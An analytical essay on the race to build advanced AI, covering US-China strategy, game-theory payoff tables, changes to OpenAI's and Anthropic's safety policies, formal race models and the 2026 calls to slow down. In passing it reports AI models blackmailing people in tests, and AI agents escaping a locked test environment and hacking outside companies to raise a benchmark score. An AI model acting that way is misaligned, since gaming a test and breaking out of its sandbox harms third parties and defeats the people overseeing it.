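The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, while the Chinese state has put its main effort elsewhere. Xu and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Harris on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that Beijing's national strategy, AI Plus, does not mention AGI. It directs officials to use AI in manufacturing, health care and other industries. American export controls have limited China's supply of chips since 2022, and Sheehan argued that a government hoarding chips for one giant project would not tell officials all over the country to use them up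 on local applications.

Harris put the opposite case to them, noting that China had begun tracking DeepSeek employees' passports, as a country might with nuclear scientists. Sheehan said that he could not rule out a secret project and that DeepSeek's founder does believe in AGI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that senior figures from four leading Chinese AI companies spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next in January 2026. Alibaba's roadmap lists superintelligence as its goal.

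Chinese leader Xi Jinping has meanwhile become more worried about AI. In July 2026 he told the country's scientists that it was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) summarises the change in his tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that later that month he called for a global effort to govern AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns. This is weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself, because a government can want both safety and its rival's chips. But it is evidence against the assumption that Beijing would refuse even to discuss such limits.

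### A game that turns on belief

Harris says that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons because the people involved see the worst outcome differently. In a nuclear war everybody loses, and each side knows that the other knows it. But someone who thinks that AI will wipe out humanity whatever he does can tell himself that building it isn't his fault. He may even find some consolation in the thought that "the end of the world has your logo on it," as Harris put it on Making Sense, because he would be the one who built humanity's successor.

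This can be modeled as a game between two developers, A and B, which may be companies or countries. The numbers are illustrative and are not Harris's. They are based on the assumption that each developer distrusts the other and so expects disaster whenever the other races. The table shows A's results, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | −100 |
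| **A races, and can control its AI** | 4 | −99 |
| **A races, and cannot control its AI** | −99 | −99 |

The single point between −100 and −99 is the logo.

Suppose A believes that it can control its AI. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets −99 by racing and −100 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way. If B believes the same about its own AI, both race and each gets −99. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the two social media platforms faced, with far worse results. Promising to hold back won't help, because each would break the promise. They need enforcement before either company owns the world economy, because after that nobody could fine it.

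Now suppose A believes that it cannot control its AI. Racing then gives A −99 whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same, so it holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. With these numbers, restraint does better on average as long as A sees at least about a 1 per cent chance that B will hold back too.

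This is the best case for Harris's line that "clarity creates agency". If both developers see that they can't control what they are building, restraint serves each of them, and no one has to enforce it. But each also has to know that the other sees it. If A understands the danger but believes that B does not, A expects B to race and so races too. Harris is therefore right to ask for common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone knows. On Making Sense he said that if political, business and financial leaders all knew about cases like Alibaba's, they would change course "even without a formal agreement or treaty". That could be true in the assurance game, but it is false in the prisoner's dilemma.

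Real people have varying degrees of confidence in control. With a prize of 4, A has to be about 99 per cent sure of control before it will race against a restrained rival. The co-founder in Harris's story was willing to go ahead at 80 per cent. In this game that makes sense only if he values winning at more than 28.5, over nine times what joint restraint is worth to him. More evidence of danger may not be enough to change his mind, because he already accepts a good deal of danger, and he would also have to value winning less.

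The logo matters less than Harris suggests unless it is worth a lot. If A valued it at 50 points instead of one, A would hold back only if it saw a nearly even chance that B would too.

Scholars have reached similar conclusions about states. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They reason that if the technology is powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, built a model in which a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As the perceived harm from losing control rises, the race gives way to a trust game and eventually to a pause that both states want. They admit that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present.

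Unlike the table above, their model also allows for unequal players. The leader may be frightened enough to pause while the country behind sees its chance and races. American opponents of a pause fear something close to this, and knowing the risks won't prevent it if the follower cares more about catching up.

### What the treaties show

Harris often cites cases in which countries agreed to stop something that had looked inevitable. His favourite is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Clear science mattered, but so did substitutes that chemical companies could sell and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside. In game-theory terms, governments changed the payoffs. AGI has no obvious substitute for someone who wants to own the world economy, although Harris proposes narrow AI as an alternative, meaning systems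 built for particular jobs in farming, teaching or manufacturing.

He also cites the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, where fallout harmed everyone and other countries could easily detect an explosion, but left underground tests legal. The superpowers went on testing and building warheads for decades, so the treaty is a good precedent for banning a dangerous side effect of a race but a poor one for ending the race.

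On The Diary Of A CEO, he also cited the Indus Waters Treaty, under which India and Pakistan shared rivers for more than 60 years despite going to war, though India had suspended it that April. A closer precedent is the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted.

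Harris concedes that AI is much harder. When his host raised climate change, he said that countries find it hardest to agree on technologies at the centre of their economies, and that AI also brings scientific and military advantages. He suggests monitoring advanced chips the way inspectors monitor uranium. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Harris's own account of the race makes this doubtful, because if labs pay for AGI by selling chatbots and train both in the same data centres, inspectors will find it hard to tell the two apart.

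### Egos, and talk of a race

Harris's account of the logo is hard to reconcile with his older argument. For a decade he had said that incentives predict results better than intentions do, but by 2025 he was explaining the race partly by chief executives' "ego" and a quasi-religious wish to meet a greater intelligence. Pride can be counted as an incentive too, and the table does so. But unlike a company's advertising revenue, how much its founder would enjoy being remembered by a machine is something outsiders can't observe. An argument that counts every private wish as an incentive predicts very little, because it can be made to fit any outcome.

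Harris gave a better answer on Making Sense when he said that the system had "selected for" ruthless people, which would mean that replacing one of them changes nothing. An executive coach to leaders at a major AI company also told him that even people at that level feel unable to steer. The game hardly depends on egos either. If the logo is removed, so that the payoff from disaster is −100 either way, a developer who believes in control still gains by racing against a restrained rival and loses nothing by racing against another racer.

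The other objection is that talk of a race can help to start one. Harris knows this danger and opened his podcast on China with an example. In 1957 an American government report warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and then sped up the building of nuclear weapons, although the Soviets turned out to have only four intercontinental missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this could provoke Beijing into joining.

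Harris can reply that he describes the race in order to stop it, and that he always says nobody can control AGI. But he also compares AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, a source of "infinite power", and says he expects the companies to succeed in building it. Roussel and colleagues found that states in their model are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. A general who believes everything Harris says has reason to hold back, but one who believes him about the power and not about the loss of control is in the prisoner's dilemma, with a better reason to race than before.

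## What the companies did under competition, 2025 to 2026

According to the incentive argument, a lab will take less care if its rivals move faster or take less care, even if its leaders would rather not. Outsiders can check this prediction. Starting in 2025, the labs put in writing what they would do in that situation.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless." OpenAI responded that it was using automated tools and testing near-final versions of its models.

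Automation can do a week's work in an hour, so a shorter test isn't always a worse one. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of, and large models acquire abilities that nobody planned. OpenAI's own explanation also fits Harris's account. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, OpenAI wrote that it now improved its models more often and that its tests had to keep up with "this faster cadence". It also promised to continue slower reviews by experts.

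The same document allows that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

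These conditions are stricter than the critics' summaries suggest, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous model is public, each further one adds less danger, so each company could truthfully say that its own release had changed very little while safeguards fell across the industry. Staying above the worst offender sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on how weak the worst offender's safeguards are. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules. Harris and Raskin had illustrated that danger in 2023 with their imaginary AlphaPersuade.

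Anthropic's retreat is more telling, because former OpenAI staff founded it to be the careful lab. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

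This closely matches Harris's argument. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because it expected reckless rivals, before any had forced it to.

The old promise was less firm than it sounded, though. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They also found that Anthropic had kept every protection already in place but weakened its plans for more capable models. The most important change was to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, which is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company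 would break. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because that could trigger a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. This is a reasonable way to play an assurance game, but neither promise applies in the race Harris describes, a close race against one careless rival.

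### Anthropic holds a model back

On 7 April, six weeks after dropping its pledge, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Contrary to what the incentive argument would predict, Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and offered it to companies such as Microsoft, which could study the danger.

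This was real restraint, but Anthropic gave up less than it would have in a full pause. It could still show its best model to large companies, and a model that helped criminals break into banks would have been a legal disaster for it. It also went on to build and supply more models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the summer.

On Making Sense the same week, Harris agreed that Anthropic "has been the safest of them all", but said that it kept releasing models even after seeing them blackmail people in tests. He called the arms race "the only story that matters" and used it to explain teenage suicides, job losses and lawsuits over copied work.

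The race doesn't explain everything the labs do, since labs in the same race behave differently. Competition may explain why they all keep building, but still leave their leaders some say in how carefully they do it.

Anthropic hoped that publishing its policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, which it calls a "race to the top". Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have since adopted such frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. This is the best evidence against Harris in the labs' record, because one competitor raised the others' standards. But the frameworks consist largely of promises about the future, and Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's clause give the two companies much the same way out of them. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

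### What formal models of the race find

Economists and philosophers have studied when competition can be expected to reduce safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and its score is its skill minus its precautions, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is.

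If every team knows every other team's skill, and each thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. If its lead is just large enough to offset a fifth of full precautions, it takes a fifth of them, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it took more, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. Extra teams make this worse because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place.

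The percentages below follow from the model's assumptions for such hostile teams, with skill spread evenly between zero and a maximum. They show how the model works and are not estimates of the real risk.

| | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Top skill is worth as much as dropping all precautions** | 67% | 83% |
| **Top skill is worth ten times as much, and teams see each other's skill** | 10% | 22% |
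| **Top skill is worth ten times as much, and each team knows only its own** | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The last row is an exception to the rule that more racers mean more danger. With five teams, the winner is likely to be so skilled that it can take every precaution and still expect to win. If the teams can see each other's skill, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut corners, and the exception disappears. Real labs are nearer to the middle row, because they publish test scores and sell their models to anyone who wants to compare them. Other versions of the model assume less hostility between teams, and the danger falls when teams mind losing less.

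*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a June 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar result in a different way. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the firms in the paper's model see enormous value in being first to AGI and divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed.

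Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. This explains why a chief executive might warn about AI and build it anyway, without relying on ego, which Harris added to his account in 2025.

According to the paper, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should also slow down, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment on the opposite assumption, that others would race past it. The difference may be that Anthropic's commitment wasn't convincing, since its escape clause gave rivals little reason to trust it.

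The other result is that restricting computing power can reduce safety when there are few firms, because they have less to spare for it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, and the paper also finds merit in a government project that puts safety first. These proposals come close to the "lock it down" answer that Harris rejects. Having fewer competitors might make the race safer, but it might also make the winner harder to control.

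### A film, a break-in and the calls to slow down

Harris told Making Sense in April that society could either wait for an AI "Chernobyl" and clamp down afterwards, or see the danger clearly and act first. He hoped that *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in 2026, would encourage the second. Its director, who is expecting a baby, asks people in AI whether this is a good time to have one. He hears from those who fear the technology, then seeks out optimists, and the third act turns to the arms race.

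The model for this was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Harris says it depressed President Ronald Reagan for weeks, and that the White House later credited it with helping bring about his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. He admits that *The AI Doc* "doesn't go all the way there". The film leaves out an argument he considers critical, that AI's benefits can't prevent its harms, which can destroy those benefits. For example, a cancer drug won't stop an engineered plague, which could leave no one alive to take the drug.

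An accident at OpenAI shook the AI labs that summer. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Harris had relayed the same worry in 2023 from callers he could not name. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than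 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought even this was "softpedaling", because the text never mentioned that AI might wipe people out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. He also cited a count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. The percentages may be low partly because some employees did not hear about the statement in time, but the 1,200 signatories are still a small part of the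 workforce.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

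He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone keeps to it.

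Amodei blamed a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse, which is Harris's diagnosis almost word for word. But he thought the pause Harris had supported in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is a fair point about laboratory work, but he overlooks that a pause can also be used to build institutions, which the staff who signed in July complained still did not exist.

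Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Other powerful people disagreed. On the day the staff published their statement, Mark Zuckerberg had argued for giving everyone "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Days before Amodei's essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

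### Trapped, or able to choose?

Some critics suspected that the calls served the labs' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argued that only rich companies could afford the compulsory testing Amodei proposed, and that limits on open models would drive smaller firms out.

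These critics may be right about who benefits, but that doesn't show whether the fears are sincere. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so firms could ask for the same rules out of self-interest or sincere alarm.

A better test is how a company responds to a rule that would bind it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused tech companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman had told reporters in July that independent auditing at the federal level "makes a lot of sense", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A company can reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones, but opposing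 the rules on offer is an odd choice if it feels trapped in a dangerous race and wants to get out.

Anthropic passes this test more easily, at least on giving evaluators access. Amodei promised access without waiting for rivals to do the same, and he called on governments to require it of every frontier lab, which is how a race to the top would start. Giving access also does little to slow a lab, because checking and reporting on its work does not in itself delay a release.

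Amodei's second step would require a much greater sacrifice, and American competition law discourages it. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly help. A lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, according to Lawfare, because the law targets agreements between competitors. Labs are therefore freest to pause unilaterally, but rivals have the least reason to copy that kind of pause.

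The federal government imposed the clearest delays of 2026. Over the summer, Nolan reports, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The rules were improvised and opaque, but they slowed companies that said they couldn't slow down alone, which is consistent with Harris's 2019 testimony about outside pressure.

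The labs' leaders have had some freedom to show restraint on their own, mostly when it was brief or required little sacrifice. They could withhold a model for a time, stop some training after an accident or promise access to evaluators. When restraint threatened their place in the race, they made it depend on what their rivals did. This supports Harris's claims about the speed of development more than his claims about how much care each lab takes.

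Releases continued after the July statement. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, after a delay to strengthen its safeguards. New models alone don't show that anyone broke a promise, because the signatories had not asked for an immediate slowdown and the labs had not agreed on a limit that a new model could break. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.
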